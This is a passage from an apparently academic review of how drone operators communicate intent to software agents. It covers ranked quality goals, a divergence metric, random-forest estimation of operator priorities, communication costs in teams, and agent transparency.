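| Play | What, with some limits on how | Trained operators and their agents | Seconds, with as few as five selections for a whole mission | Tasks that have no play, and usually the why |
| Numerical trade-offs | How | Software, and people who know what the numbers mean | Seconds to enter, longer to decide on | The task and its purpose |
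| Free text | Why, what and how | People and language models | As long as it takes to say or type a sentence | Whatever the writer assumes the reader knows |

The forms are easy to combine because each leaves out different things. Miller, for example, suggests that a complete system should keep specific plans and also general policies that cover unexpected situations. A pilot could call "Watch" as a play and have the software apply a standing set of preferences. After the two trucks drive off, the play would no longer fit, but the preference for staying unnoticed would still help the autopilot choose a path.

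### Can a fixed vocabulary ever be enough?

All the forms except free text depend on a vocabulary chosen in advance, which leaves out whatever its designers did not foresee. Suppose a funeral procession enters the area and the pilot wants the drone to stay away from it out of respect. Raising the priority of stealth doesn't express this, because the pilot wants the drone to stay away even if the mourners don't notice it. Increasing the minimum distance from the compound doesn't express it either, because the procession is moving. The pilot can only approximate the instruction, and the agents will have no record of the real reason.

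Designers can add terms to the list, but each one gives a busy operator more to search through and remember. Values help somewhat because they apply to more situations than specific actions do, as the law-enforcement experiment with commander's intent showed. But a value still has to be on the list before anyone can use it.

With a language model, the pilot can simply say "Keep away from the funeral". This is a strong reply to the objection, but it brings back a problem that explicit representations were supposed to solve, because systems that share the same record can still interpret it differently. If the autopilot, the route planner and the sensor software each interpret the sentence separately, one may keep the drone 500 metres from the procession while another plans for two kilometres.

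One agent could translate the sentence into a structured record, show it to the pilot and pass it to the other agents. The display might read "Avoid: procession on the east road, 2 km, until it leaves the area". The pilot can check this more easily than a paragraph, and can change the distance without rewriting the sentence. A wrong translation would reach every agent, so this approach depends on the pilot having time to check the record.

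The translating agent should also keep the original sentence and flag any part it could not convert, in line with Miller's rule that a subordinate must report when it can't comply. If the autopilot cannot track a moving procession, the pilot needs to see "procession not tracked" straight away. Otherwise, the pilot will assume the drone is keeping its distance and may not discover the mistake until it flies over the mourners.

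## How well does a ranked list of priorities capture what an operator wants?

A ranked list gives a usable but rough picture. When Schneider tested one with drone operators, all of them could rank their priorities, and they changed the ranking as the mission developed. However, operators in the same situation often ranked the same goals very differently, and software that estimated their rankings made errors about as large as these differences.

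The list is part of a scheme called Operationalized Intent, which Schneider and Miller (2018) proposed in *Operationalized Intent for Communication in Human-Agent Teams* and Schneider developed in detail two years later. The scheme covers only how the operator wants a task done. The operator still tells the agents what to do, and the agents use the list to choose between ways of doing it.

### How the scheme works

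The scheme records an operator's intent in two lists. One ranks quality goals, such as keeping the target in view or staying over it longer. Operators and designers choose the goals before anyone uses the system, and only the order changes during a mission.

The other list contains execution constraints, which limit what the agents may do. A constraint has the status "normal" while it isn't affecting any agent's behaviour and "enforced" while it is. A minimum safe altitude, for example, is normal while the drone cruises well above it and enforced when it stops the autopilot from descending further. To land, the operator has to change the status to "overridden", and every agent then ignores the limit. Operators can override soft constraints, but nobody can override hard ones.

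Showing the status could also help the operator understand the agents. A pilot who sees that the altitude limit is enforced knows at once why the drone has levelled off.

A separate program, the intent agent, maintains the lists for one operator. It estimates the order of the goals from data about the situation and about what the operator and the other agents are doing, then publishes the result to the autopilot, the route planner and every other agent. The operator can move any goal up or down directly. The intent agent can also use the mission plan to publish a forecast of the order, so that a route planner can prepare for a phase when speed will matter more than fuel.

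Only the intent agent estimates the operator's intent, so different companies can build the other agents without each writing its own software to do this. The companies only need to agree on what the goals mean.

### Which goals belong on the list

Schneider sets six tests for a quality goal:

- At least one agent can do one of its tasks differently when the goal's rank changes.
- At least one operator understands the goal and can say how important it is.
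- Operators can tell it apart from the other goals.
- Designers can put it in a form that software can calculate with.
- Agents can pursue it to a greater or lesser degree.
- Agents can act against it when other goals matter more.

"Operate safely" fails at least three of these tests, even though it looks like an obvious first entry. It is too vague for software to calculate with, it overlaps with other goals, and nobody expects an agent to sacrifice it for another goal. Operators would presumably always rank it first, so its rank would give the agents no information.

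Schneider splits it into a hard constraint, "Do not operate above critical thresholds", and a quality goal, "Avoid operation outside normal range". Suppose an engine normally runs below 90 degrees and fails at 110. If the operator ranks the quality goal above punctuality, the autopilot keeps the engine below 90 even if the drone arrives late. If the operator ranks punctuality higher, the autopilot may let the engine reach 105, but never 110.

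To find goals for the drone, the researchers used goal-directed task analysis. They divided the operator's overall goal into smaller ones, listed the decisions each required and identified the information needed for each decision. They then attached possible quality goals to these smaller goals and checked them with drone pilots.

The final list had nine goals, including keeping custody of the target (not losing track of it), staying on station, reaching the target on time, manoeuvrability, searching effectively and being able to attack again. Some of these goals conflict. Staying on station for a long time requires saving fuel, but manoeuvring and arriving on time can both use a lot of it. Others are sometimes irrelevant. For example, searching doesn't matter during an attack.

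Schneider expects a list of fewer than five goals to produce only simple changes in behaviour and a list of more than ten to strain an operator's memory, but gives no ideal length.

The first test caused a problem because the study's simulator had only two agents, an autopilot and a program that issued warnings. The researchers added imaginary agents, including a route planner and a sensor manager, so that more goals would be relevant. Some of the nine goals may therefore have passed the first test only because of the imaginary agents.

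### Measuring the difference between two rankings

Schneider compares two rankings of the same goals with a number called divergence:

D = 2Σ|R<sub>A,i</sub> − R<sub>B,i</sub>| / (n² − n mod 2)

Here *n* is the number of goals, and R<sub>A,i</sub> and R<sub>B,i</sub> are the ranks of goal *i* in the two lists. The term "n mod 2" is 1 if *n* is odd and 0 if it is even. D is twice the total number of places the goals move between the two lists, divided by the largest value that doubled total could have. It is 0 for identical lists and 1 for lists that are as different as possible.

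For nine goals, the denominator is 81 − 1 = 80. If two neighbouring goals swap places, each moves one place, so D = 2 × 2 / 80 = 0.05. If the first and fifth goals swap, each moves four places and D = 2 × 8 / 80 = 0.2. If the first and last swap, each moves eight places and D = 2 × 16 / 80 = 0.4.

The table adds Spearman's rank correlation, the common measure that gave 0.8 in the earlier example of a commander and a subordinate.

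| Difference between two rankings of nine goals | Divergence | Spearman's correlation | Chance that two random rankings are at least this close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two neighbours swap | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.002% |
| Two separate pairs of neighbours swap | 0.1 | 0.97 | 0.014% |
| First and fifth swap | 0.2 | 0.73 | 0.2% |
| First and last swap | 0.4 | −0.07 | 6.4% |
| The whole order reverses | 1 | −1 | 100% |

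Two random rankings differ by 0.67 on average, so a divergence of 0.4 is better than chance but still large.

The same divergence can describe very different disagreements. Suppose one operator ranks the goals A, B, C, D, E, F, G, H, I and another ranks them C, D, A, B, G, H, E, F, I. Eight goals move two places each, so the divergence is again 0.4. But the first operator's top goal drops only to third, and Spearman's correlation is 0.73 instead of −0.07. Spearman's formula squares each difference, so large moves count for more. Schneider found no evidence that they should, so counted every place equally.

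That is a reasonable starting point, but it means a swap at the bottom of the list counts as much as one at the top. Schneider told the operators to put irrelevant goals at the bottom in any order. If two operators agree exactly on the top four goals and order the other five at random, their lists will still differ by 0.2 on average. A divergence of that size may therefore make no difference to what an agent should do.

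### Testing the list with drone operators

Schneider recruited four pilots and three sensor operators from a working drone squadron. They had flown drones for an average of 1,489 hours. They normally worked in crews, but the simulator put one person in charge of the whole aircraft, so each received about an hour of training on the controls and the ranking task. Schneider, Miller and McGuirl (2023) later wrote about such rankings in *Assessing Quality Goal Rankings as a Method for Communicating Operator Intent*.

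Each operator flew three missions, in which the researchers repeatedly disrupted a stable situation. In the first, the operator began by watching a compound. A new airspace restriction forced the operator to plan another route, an important target drove away, and an order to strike came later. In the second, a generator failed during a search for targets. The operator later supported an attack by a crewed aircraft and had to find its pilot after the aircraft was lost. The third began with a thunderstorm between the drone and a convoy it had to meet by a deadline. The drone then lost its control link for a while, and the operator later had to support troops under fire.

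The researchers paused each mission five to seven times so the operator could drag the nine goals into order on a screen. This produced 131 rankings, but because the missions were paused, the study can't show whether people could rank the goals while flying.

Between them, the operators placed each goal at every rank, except that nobody put custody of the target last. Time on station came first only once, probably because the missions were short and began with full tanks. "Maximize Mission Effects" ranked high almost throughout, so it did little to distinguish one situation from another. Schneider suggests narrowing it to "Maximize Weapon Effects".

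Operators' priorities also shifted during each mission. An operator's two most different rankings in a mission typically differed by more than 0.4. Consecutive rankings often differed much less, so the larger shifts built up over several events.

Some of this variation may be noise. No operator gave the same ranking twice in a mission, and Schneider reports no test of whether people rank the goals the same way when nothing has changed. But rearranging five irrelevant goals can produce a divergence of at most 0.3, so the largest shifts must have involved goals that mattered to operators, unless they considered more than five goals irrelevant.

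### Do operators in the same situation agree?

If experienced operators have similar priorities in similar situations, designers can build one estimator for everyone who does the job. Otherwise, the software has to learn each operator's priorities.

The researchers compared the operators' rankings at 19 points in the missions. The operators' divergences differed significantly from those of random rankings at 17 points, and the other two points had data from only four people. But the agreement was weak, with the typical divergence significantly above 0.4 at 12 of the 19 points and significantly below it at only two. Schneider estimates that any two operators had about a 50 per cent chance of differing by at least as much as two rankings with the first and last items swapped.

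Much of the agreement may reflect which goals applied at the time. If two operators agreed that four particular goals mattered and five didn't, but ordered the goals within each group at random, their rankings would differ by 0.325 on average, which is less than the actual operators' rankings usually did.

Schneider then left out the operator who differed most from the others in each mission. The typical divergence was significantly above 0.4 at only four points and significantly below it at three, with no significant difference at the other 12. Schneider concludes that the remaining operators' intent was cohesive. The evidence for this is weak, because removing the people who disagree most makes any group look more united. With so few people left, the typical divergence could also be well above 0.4 even where the test found no significant difference. Schneider also describes the unusual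 operators as having a different perspective rather than a wrong one, and an agent would have to work with them too.

Familiarity seems to have helped operators agree. They disagreed a lot at the start of the third mission, when they faced an ambiguous and unusual choice about the storm and the deadline. They agreed much more when they later supported troops under fire, a task they knew well. Schneider expects more training with the list to improve agreement. Even so, a general estimator will probably be least accurate in unfamiliar situations, where agents most need guidance.

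It also isn't clear what the operators disagreed about. They may have had different tactics in mind, or they may have wanted the same thing but understood the goals' names differently. Two people could easily mean different things by "mission effects". Winner and colleagues largely avoided this problem by having people rank specific courses of action.

Researchers could test this by showing operators several possible flight paths, as Shaikh and Goodrich did with robots, and checking whether their rankings predict which path they choose. If their choices differed as their rankings predicted, the list would be capturing real differences between people. Operators who ranked their priorities differently but chose the same path would be disagreeing mostly about words.

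### Estimating the ranking from flight data

Schneider next tested whether a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, could estimate the rankings. Each tree sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the drone is close to restricted airspace. The trees are each trained on a different random sample of the data.

In this version, every tree ranked the nine goals. The program gave each goal more points the higher a tree ranked it, then ordered the goals by their total points. It could therefore produce rankings that no operator had given. This was necessary because nine goals have 362,880 possible orders and the study had collected only 131 rankings.

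The program used up to 113 pieces of information about the aircraft, the sensors, the route, the weather, the positions of important places and the operator's use of the controls. It made a new estimate every four seconds. The researchers trained it on 16 flights and tested it on the other five. They assumed that an operator's priorities stayed the same until something disturbed the situation.

They built five versions with different inputs. The versions' median divergences were between 0.4 and 0.45 around the moments when operators had given their rankings. Random guessing would average 0.67, so the versions did clearly better, but half their estimates were still off by at least as much as swapping the first and last priorities.

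Schneider reports no comparison with a fixed list. The operators nearly always ranked custody and manoeuvrability high and time on station low, so a fixed list that ranked them roughly that way might have done almost as well.

### Comparing the estimator with the operators

Schneider also compared the estimates with how much the operators differed from one another. For each situation, the baseline was the middle half of the divergences between all pairs of operators. If an estimator differed from an operator about as much as another operator did, 25 per cent of its estimates would be worse than the baseline, 50 per cent within it and 25 per cent better. The best version had 16.4 per cent worse, 42.8 per cent within and 40.8 per cent better.

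The program could have beaten the baseline by learning what a typical operator wanted, without learning much about the person who was flying. An estimate near the middle of a group's rankings will tend to be closer to each member than the members are to each other. Suppose three people are 170, 180 and 190 centimetres tall. They differ from each other by about 13 centimetres on average, but someone who guesses 180 for all of them is wrong by only about 7 on average.

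The errors were somewhat larger across whole flights than around the rankings, with a median of 0.5. Excluding one flight by an operator with unusual priorities lowered the median to 0.4.

The training data also included other operators flying the same three missions used for testing, with the same sequence of events. Every flight began with full tanks and used fuel at a nearly constant rate, so the fuel level showed how much time had passed. The three versions of the program that used fuel data performed best overall. They may have partly learned what operators usually want ten minutes into a particular mission, which would be useless in a new one.

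### Sudden changes

More than 80 per cent of the estimates were identical to the one before. This stability makes the agents more predictable and spares the operator repeated corrections, but the estimator was sometimes slow to respond when priorities changed.

In one test flight, the generator failed and the operator's priorities changed. The program's estimate of those priorities did not adjust, even though its data fully recorded the failure, and the divergence between the two jumped. The program also missed a change when an aircraft lost its control link, but its data did not include the state of the link. Later in the flight with the generator failure, the divergence fell from 0.45 to 0.2 during one situation, but this took about five minutes.

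The generator failure may have been too rare for the program to learn from, because it happened in only one of the three missions. Schneider found that the program also made little use of sparse data such as radio and chat messages.

This is a bad time for the estimate to be wrong, because an operator trying to restart a generator would also have to notice that the agents were following old priorities and correct the list. The result supports Schneider's requirement that corrections be easy, although nobody in the study had to make one.

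### Does asking for the top priority help?

An operator with no time to rank nine goals might still be able to name the most important one. Schneider tested whether this would help by giving some versions of the program the operator's top goal. The best version also received the operator's identity. The score in this table combines how often the estimates were worse than, within or better than the baseline, and a lower score is better.

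| Fuel data | Top goal | Operator's identity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 0.574 |
| No | Yes | No | 0.552 |
| Yes | No | No | 0.530 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 0.526 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.418 |

Knowing the top goal improved the score by 0.022 without fuel data and by only 0.004 with it. Adding the operator's identity improved the score by 0.108, so the benefit seems to have come mainly from knowing who was flying, though Schneider did not test identity without the top goal.

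Even this is uncertain, because the five versions did not differ significantly in the test around the moments of ranking (p = 0.97). If they were all equally accurate, differences at least this large would appear by chance 97 per cent of the time. The test used only five flights, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

Schneider, Engle and Miller (2022) report in *Estimating Operationalized Intent using Random Forests* that explicit communication and the operator's identity can both make the estimator more accurate. The table gives some support for the claim about identity but very little for the claim about communication.

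The program's yes-or-no tests used the top goal more often than anything else. This is weak evidence that the information was valuable, because the training method builds each tree to separate cases with different top goals and so would favour that information anyway.

However, the program did not fully use the information it received, because it could still rank the operator's stated top goal lower in its estimate. If it ranked that goal fifth, for example, moving the goal to first and shifting the four above it down one place would always bring the estimate closer to the operator's ranking, by between 0.05 and 0.2. This simple rule might make asking for the top goal much more worthwhile.

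The burden of asking operators for their top goal during flight is also unknown, because the researchers never did so. They took the top goal from the full rankings operators gave while the simulation was paused.

### From a ranking to an action

No agent acted on any of these rankings. If agents did, two of them could follow the same list and make different choices, because a ranking shows which goal matters more but not how much more.

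Suppose the operator ranks keeping the target in view first, saving fuel second and arriving on time third. One flight path scores 1.0, 0.2 and 0.2 on these goals, and another scores 0.6, 0.9 and 0.9. If the autopilot weights the goals 3, 2 and 1, the first path gets 3.6 points and the second gets 4.5, so the autopilot chooses the second. If the route planner weights them 9, 3 and 1, the first path gets 9.8 and the second gets 9.0, so the planner chooses the first.

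Designers could prevent this by giving every agent the same weights, but the weights would express a strength of preference that the operator never stated. Operators could supply the weights themselves, as in the numerical method that Shaikh and Goodrich tested, though they would have more to think about. Schneider lets each agent's designers decide how to use the ranking.

The study therefore can't show whether a team would work better with the list. Schneider did not collect data on mission performance or test the execution constraints, and reports no measure of workload. The dissertation leaves comparing teams with and without the full system to future work.

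That comparison should include a third group whose agents all follow one fixed ranking. If this group did as well as the group with the full system, the benefit would come from giving every agent the same priorities, and estimating the operator's changing intent would add nothing.

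## How much intent can people communicate when they are busy?

People usually communicate very little intent when they are busy. In one experiment with a language-model agent, most people who could message their teammate sent fewer than one message per game. A few words can still redirect a whole team if the receivers already know what those words imply, but misunderstandings are easier to miss when people say less.

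### What a message costs

In *Grounding in communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) list eleven "costs", or kinds of effort, involved in getting both sides to believe the receiver has understood. Two fall on the speaker, who formulates and produces the message, and two on the receiver, who takes it in and understands it. The other seven fall on both and come from starting an exchange, delays, imprecise timing, changes of speaker, pointing things out, mistakes and repairs.

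Suppose a pilot wants the route planner to keep the drone from being noticed. The pilot has to work out what the planner should do differently, choose the words, and say or type them. The software uses almost no resources to receive the message, but it may still misinterpret it, and the pilot then has to do more work to find and correct the mistake.

People trade careful wording against speed. Someone writing a letter can take a long time over each sentence because nobody is waiting. In live conversation even a short pause can cause trouble, so speakers use simpler sentences and correct themselves as they go. A busy pilot also needs to be able to give a rough instruction first and correct it afterwards, which is impossible with an interface that accepts only complete, correct commands.

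The medium also affects how much intent busy people can communicate. Most people find speaking easier than typing, but text stays on the screen, so they can check it later. Brennan writes in *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers* that people confirm larger chunks at a time in email than in speech. This saves effort unless an early part of a long message turns out to be wrong. Homaeian, Wallace and Scott (2021) warn in *Joint Action Storyboards* that even subtle changes to an interface can significantly affect how people reach a shared understanding.

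How carefully people check information depends on what they need it for. Clark and Brennan describe calls to British directory enquiries in which customers repeated the number back more than 70 per cent of the time. A new altitude is worth checking as carefully, but a mild preference for saving fuel probably isn't.

Teams also pay four overheads, which *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* takes from earlier research:

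- **Synchronisation:** waiting for someone else to finish, as when the sensor software can't film until the autopilot reaches its circle.
- **Communication:** the effort of managing a handoff.
- **Redirection:** time wasted on the old plan after somebody has announced a new one.
- **Diagnosis:** the extra work of finding the cause of a problem when several team members could be responsible.

These overheads limit how finely a team can usefully divide its work. Four runners can share a 400-metre relay, but 24 would lose more time passing the baton than they would gain from having fresh runners.

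### Who does the work

Schneider estimates how the work divides between one sender and one receiver when coordination is fully explicit and when it is fully implicit, with the sender communicating only what is critical. This table combines the estimates for communicating and for keeping track of each other's situation.

| Work | Sender, explicit | Receiver, explicit | Sender, implicit | Receiver, implicit |
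|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working out what the receiver should do | Full | None | Partial | Partial |
| Wording or understanding the message | Full | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Sending or receiving it | Full | Full | Partial | Partial |
| Following one's own situation | Full | Full | Full | Full |
| Following the other's situation | Full | None | Full | Full |
| Tracking how the other understands its own situation | Full | None | Partial | Partial |
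| Tracking how the other understands one's own situation | None | None | Partial | Partial |

If "full" counts as 1 and "partial" as a half, implicit coordination reduces the sender's work from 6 to 4.5 and increases the receiver's from 2.5 to 4.5, so the total rises slightly, from 8.5 to 9. These sums are crude because the different kinds of work are unlikely to be equally hard.

Moving work from one person to another may not help much if both are equally busy. It helps more when the receiver is software, because its extra work doesn't add to the operator's workload unless the software makes a mistake. But the operator still has to monitor the agent's situation, even with fewer messages.

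### One operator and six agents

The time saved by changing a shared priority instead of instructing each agent separately grows with the number of agents. In an example with invented numbers, an operator with six agents decides that staying unnoticed now matters more than saving fuel. The operator could instruct the agents separately, which for each agent takes 5 seconds to work out what it should do, 4 seconds to word and send the instruction, and 3 seconds to check the response. Or the operator could change a priority that all six agents read, which takes 3 seconds to find the entry and 2 seconds to move it, but would still have to check six responses.

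Suppose each agent misunderstands a separate instruction 5 per cent of the time and misapplies the shared priority 15 per cent of the time, because it has to work out the priority's implications itself. Suppose also that the operator catches every mistake and spends 12 seconds correcting it with a new instruction.

| Operator's average time | Six separate instructions | One shared priority |
|---|---|---|
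| Working out what to send | 30 s | 3 s |
| Wording and sending | 24 s | 2 s |
| Checking six responses | 18 s | 18 s |
| Repairing mistakes | 3.6 s | 10.8 s |
| Total | 75.6 s | 33.8 s |

Setting a shared priority takes less than half as long as instructing each agent separately, and would stay quicker unless agents misapplied it more than about 73 per cent of the time. An operator who gives separate instructions and checks each response before moving on reaches the first agent after 9 seconds and the last after 69, so the six agents spend a combined 234 seconds following the old priority. That total falls to 30 seconds if they all receive the shared priority after 5 seconds.

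Checking takes more than half the remaining time, so a faster menu would save very little. An operator who skipped the checks would finish in 5 seconds. But if the agents' mistakes are independent, there is a 62 per cent chance that at least one of the six has misapplied the priority, and the operator wouldn't know.

The saving also depends on the agents needing the same information. If the operator wants to send them to six different targets, one shared priority can't replace the six instructions.

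### Do better teams say less?

Butchibabu and colleagues cite a 2004 chapter by MacMillan, Entin and Serfaty on communication overhead, the time and mental effort that exchanging information can take. The chapter also links increased communication to information overload. Butchibabu and colleagues investigated which messages are worth the effort.

Thirteen teams of four searched nine virtual rooms for coloured blocks and delivered them as quickly as possible. Players could see only the blocks in the room they were in and couldn't see where their teammates were. They had to stay silent and communicate by choosing messages from menus. Teams sent an average of 1.4 messages per block when they needed six blue blocks, and 3.4 when they needed six blocks of five colours in a set order. Teams therefore needed to communicate more when the task was harder, which is when people have less attention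 to spare for it.

Across all the teams, players volunteered information roughly ten times as often as they gave commands or asked for something. On the two harder tasks, the five fastest teams volunteered information at a higher rate than the five slowest. When the order of colours mattered, the fastest teams sent more messages about the blocks the team needed next, such as which room contained a yellow one. On the easiest task, the slowest teams sent more status updates, such as "I am in Room A1".

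The finding about the next blocks is tentative. Its p-value was .039, above the .017 threshold the researchers had set to allow for multiple comparisons. They also appear to have counted messages per second, so a team that sent the same messages about each block but delivered it sooner would have a higher rate. Faster delivery could therefore partly explain the higher message rate, rather than result from it. Butchibabu and colleagues do cite a 2012 experiment with a similar result, in which simulated agents performed better when they shared their intentions than when they shared facts about the world.

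Other evidence conflicts on whether good teams talk less. On the podcast MINDWORKS, one of Daniel Serfaty's guests describes good teams who knew each other's roles, spoke only about the important parts of a situation, and talked less than poor teams. But *Team Communication as a Collaborative Process* found that effective teams in a remote search task had a higher speech rate and used particular ways of confirming that they understood each other under time pressure.

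*Coordination, Overload and Team Performance* (Lerch, Cadiz and colleagues, 1998) found that how much people in management teams communicated, and what about, predicted both coordination and overload, but only coordination predicted success. So cutting messages to relieve overload may be a mistake if it also makes the team less coordinated. Marlow and colleagues (2018) note that researchers have defined and measured communication in many ways, which probably explains some of the disagreement between studies. But earlier analyses they cite consistently link sharing information to better performance.

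People can also coordinate through their movements, without sending messages. *Measuring Implicit Spatial Coordination in Teams* (2025) analysed 34 four-person teams in a search-and-rescue task. Teams with more spatial specialisation performed better. Teams whose members adapted moderately to each other's positions seemed to do best, although the evidence for this was marginal. An agent that estimates intent from a pilot's behaviour uses the same kind of information, which the pilot provides without extra effort.

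### Messaging a language-model agent

*Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when a person and an agent can message each other during fast work. Participants made burgers in a video-game kitchen with an agent running on GPT-4o mini, a small language model. They moved their chef with the keyboard and could send one of 11 ready-made messages by clicking it with the mouse. The agent wrote its own messages, each under ten words long.

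The researchers assigned people to four groups, which differed in who could send messages. Each person played three games with each of two versions of the agent, only one of which tried to infer the person's intentions. This table averages the best scores across the two versions.

| Who could send messages | Average best score |
|---|---|
| Both | 164.4 |
| Only the agent | 169.1 |
| Only the person | 172.1 |
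| Neither | 179.0 |

Messaging had a statistically significant effect on scores. The gap between the top and bottom groups was about 15 points, the value of the burger worth the fewest points. Teams with two-way messaging also had more failures, such as missed orders and kitchen fires, than teams in which only the person could send messages.

In written answers, people said that sending messages added to their workload and hurt their performance. Most of those who could receive messages found it hard to pay attention to them and watched what the agent did instead. These comments are the main evidence that messaging was a burden, but they don't show how large it was.

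The reason for the lower scores isn't clear, because most people sent hardly any messages. Reading the agent's messages may have distracted them, and some noticed that its words didn't match its actions. The groups might also have differed in skill, since each had only 16 to 18 people after the researchers excluded 12 of the original 80. A newer model's messages might match its actions more often, but people would still have to read them while playing.

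Messages also had less to add in this kitchen than in the block search, because both players could see the whole room and what the other was carrying. It was less clear which burger the other player was making, since the recipes shared ingredients. Some participants said the agent's messages helped them avoid duplicating work. Similarly, a drone operator can see the aircraft turn but not why the route planner chose the turn. Messages should be most useful when they provide information that people can't see for themselves.

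### Making intent cheaper to communicate

A short shared vocabulary reduces the effort of wording a message. The teams in the block search worked with fixed menus, but Zhang and colleagues' participants mostly ignored theirs, even though each message took only a click. They may have been reluctant to reach for the mouse while cooking. A pilot whose hands are busy might do better with a few spoken terms. Named plays are another way to shorten messages.

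Scali and Macredie, in *Shared Mental Models as a Way of Managing Transparency*, suggest changing the vocabulary when pressure rises. In their example, an agent gives a driver the exact position of every place to visit. When there are too many, it names only the next one and describes where the others are concentrated. They argue that the driver must practise with both kinds of description beforehand. They planned to test this proposal. The same idea could also work when a person communicates intent to an agent. A pilot might rank nine goals before the flight and choose between "quiet" and "fast" during it.

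Defaults that persist save even more effort, because people need to communicate only the exceptions. *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* gives the example of drivers, who coordinate with strangers by following the same rules. A driver rushing someone to hospital can switch on the hazard lights to warn others not to expect normal driving. The example makes it plausible that defaults save effort, but doesn't show how much.

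People can also restore an old default at the wrong time. During a flight from Dallas to Miami, an airline dispatcher noticed thunderstorms ahead and arranged a new route with the captain and air traffic control. The next control centre, which lacked complete weather information, put the aircraft back on its original route. The captain agreed, assuming the centre knew about the storms. The aircraft circled south of the storms until it ran low on fuel, and the crew then flew through them. Storing the reason with the route change might have prevented this, because the next centre would have seen "avoiding thunderstorms" before cancelling the change.

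The case for one-step correction comes mainly from research on conversation. Clark and Brennan explain that mistakes tend to snowball, because failing to understand one sentence makes the next harder to follow. Speakers therefore interrupt themselves to correct a mistake as soon as they notice it. Correcting oneself also takes fewer words and turns than being corrected by someone else. An operator who has just moved the wrong priority should similarly be able to undo the move at once, in the same place. This research doesn't show how much time a pilot would save by pressing one button instead of three.

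Agents also need to choose when to interrupt. *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* cites work by Dismukes, Young and Sumwalt on interruptions that contributed to aviation accidents. In some cases, air traffic controllers asked pilots for information during a checklist, and the pilots then missed critical steps. An agent should hold a question about fuel until the checklist is finished, but give a collision warning immediately. These cases show that badly timed messages can be dangerous, but they don't measure how much good timing improves performance.

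To time messages this way, an agent must estimate how busy the person is, and the obvious signals can be misleading. The 2017 framework for robot teammates treats faster speech as a sign of rising workload. If effective teams also speak faster, an agent using that signal might withhold information from a team that is coping well.

Preparation supports all these measures, because people have to learn the vocabulary and agree on the defaults in advance. Butchibabu and colleagues suggest that ten minutes of practice together may explain why even their slower teams mostly volunteered information. The Association for Psychological Science's *Quality Beats Quantity in Team Communications* reports that better communication improved performance in face-to-face teams and in teams whose members already knew each other, but found no such effect in virtual teams or teams whose members did not know each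 other. If this also applies to software, better-worded messages from an agent may help little until the operator has worked with the agent for a while.

### When too little gets said

People can mistake silence for understanding. In another case from *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, Gary asked his production associate, Veronica, to send a colleague the presentation from a talk in Scotland so that he could repeat it in Vienna. Veronica sent the slides but not the handouts for an exercise, because she didn't know that Gary meant both. The colleague didn't know the handouts existed, so he never asked for them. Gary took his silence as a sign that everything had arrived, and discovered the mistake only the day before the trip.

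The same thing can happen with an agent. If the route planner misses a change of priority, it has no reason to ask about it, and the pilot may read the lack of questions as agreement. The pilot may then attribute the planner's odd choices to weather or terrain, so the misunderstanding grows.

A message can also be too short to get a useful answer. In a flight simulation, an airline crew saw signs of a fuel leak but suspected a faulty gauge. The captain realised that a real leak would make one wing lighter and the aircraft harder to handle, so he asked the first officer, who was flying, "Are you having any trouble?" The first officer was working hard to keep the aircraft level but was succeeding, so he said no. The crew needed another ten minutes to establish that the leak was real. Asking whether the aircraft felt unbalanced would have taken perhaps a second longer.

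One remedy is to have receivers report back what they have understood. *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* gives a reason to doubt this remedy: Veronica would probably have described what she was sending only if she was unsure, and then she would have asked. Gary could have done more to prevent the mistake by explaining that he wanted the same programme in Vienna as in Scotland. This is a hindsight judgement about a single case, but it fits the finding that subordinates agreed with their commander more after a surprise if they knew the commander's values.

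Reporting back should work better with software, which can do it every time, not only when it is unsure. But "priority received" shows only that the message arrived, while "climbing to 3,000 metres to avoid being noticed" shows how the agent interpreted it. Checking six reports like the second would take the 18 seconds in the earlier example. An operator with less time should start with the agent whose mistake would be hardest to undo.

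## Does it help when the agent shows and explains its own intent?

When an agent shows and explains its intent, people can usually predict it better and decide when to follow it, but the team's results improve less reliably. A short account of the agent's reasons seems to provide most of the benefit, and further detail sometimes makes people perform worse. An explanation is also of little use to someone who can't change what the agent does next.

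### Seeing, predicting and redirecting

Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004) write in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* that people acting together have to agree to cooperate, maintain common ground, and be able to predict and redirect each other. Automation is often hard to predict. The flight management system, the software that flies an airliner's planned route, has sometimes left pilots wondering what it was doing, why, and what it would do next. An agent that adapts to its operator can be even harder to predict, because its behaviour keeps changing.

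Putting information on a screen doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice it. In an Army exercise that Klein and colleagues observed, a critical event appeared on a large shared display. The brigade commander couldn't tell whether one of his staff had seen it, so he called to make sure.

*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) describes three properties that designers should build into a team of people and robots. Observability means teammates can see the relevant parts of each other's status and knowledge. Predictability means they can rely on each other's actions when planning their own. Directability means they can influence each other's behaviour, whether by a command, a suggestion or a warning. All three apply in both directions, so an automated route planner should also be able to warn the pilot about a storm.

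Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, had already argued that people need to see what an agent will do next and to redirect it easily. Suppose a display shows that the route planner will fly the drone over a village in four minutes to save fuel. A pilot who can rank "stay unnoticed" above "save fuel" can fix the route in seconds. Without that control, the pilot has to fly by hand, switch off the planner and lose its help with the weather, or let the drone fly over the village. The four-button display in the US Army's experimental helicopter avoided this problem by letting pilots change the estimate it showed.

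An operator can redirect an agent by changing its priorities or by proposing a different action. In an example from *Issues in Human‒Agent Communication* (Barnes, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2019), an agent sends a ground robot to watch a bridge, and the robot falls behind schedule just as the job becomes more urgent. The operator can give timeliness more weight and let the agent produce a new plan, or can propose sending an aircraft and ask the agent to work out the consequences. Changing the weight takes less thought, but proposing the aircraft is better when the operator knows what to do and can't easily express why in the agent's terms.

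Johnson and colleagues warn that too much information can be as much of a problem as too little, so designers should aim for enough of each property to support the work.

### Three levels of transparency

Transparency is the extent to which a person can see what an agent is doing, why, and what it expects to happen. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) divides transparency into three levels, which correspond roughly to perceiving a situation, understanding it and predicting what comes next.

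| Level | What the agent shows | Example from a route planner |
|---|---|---|
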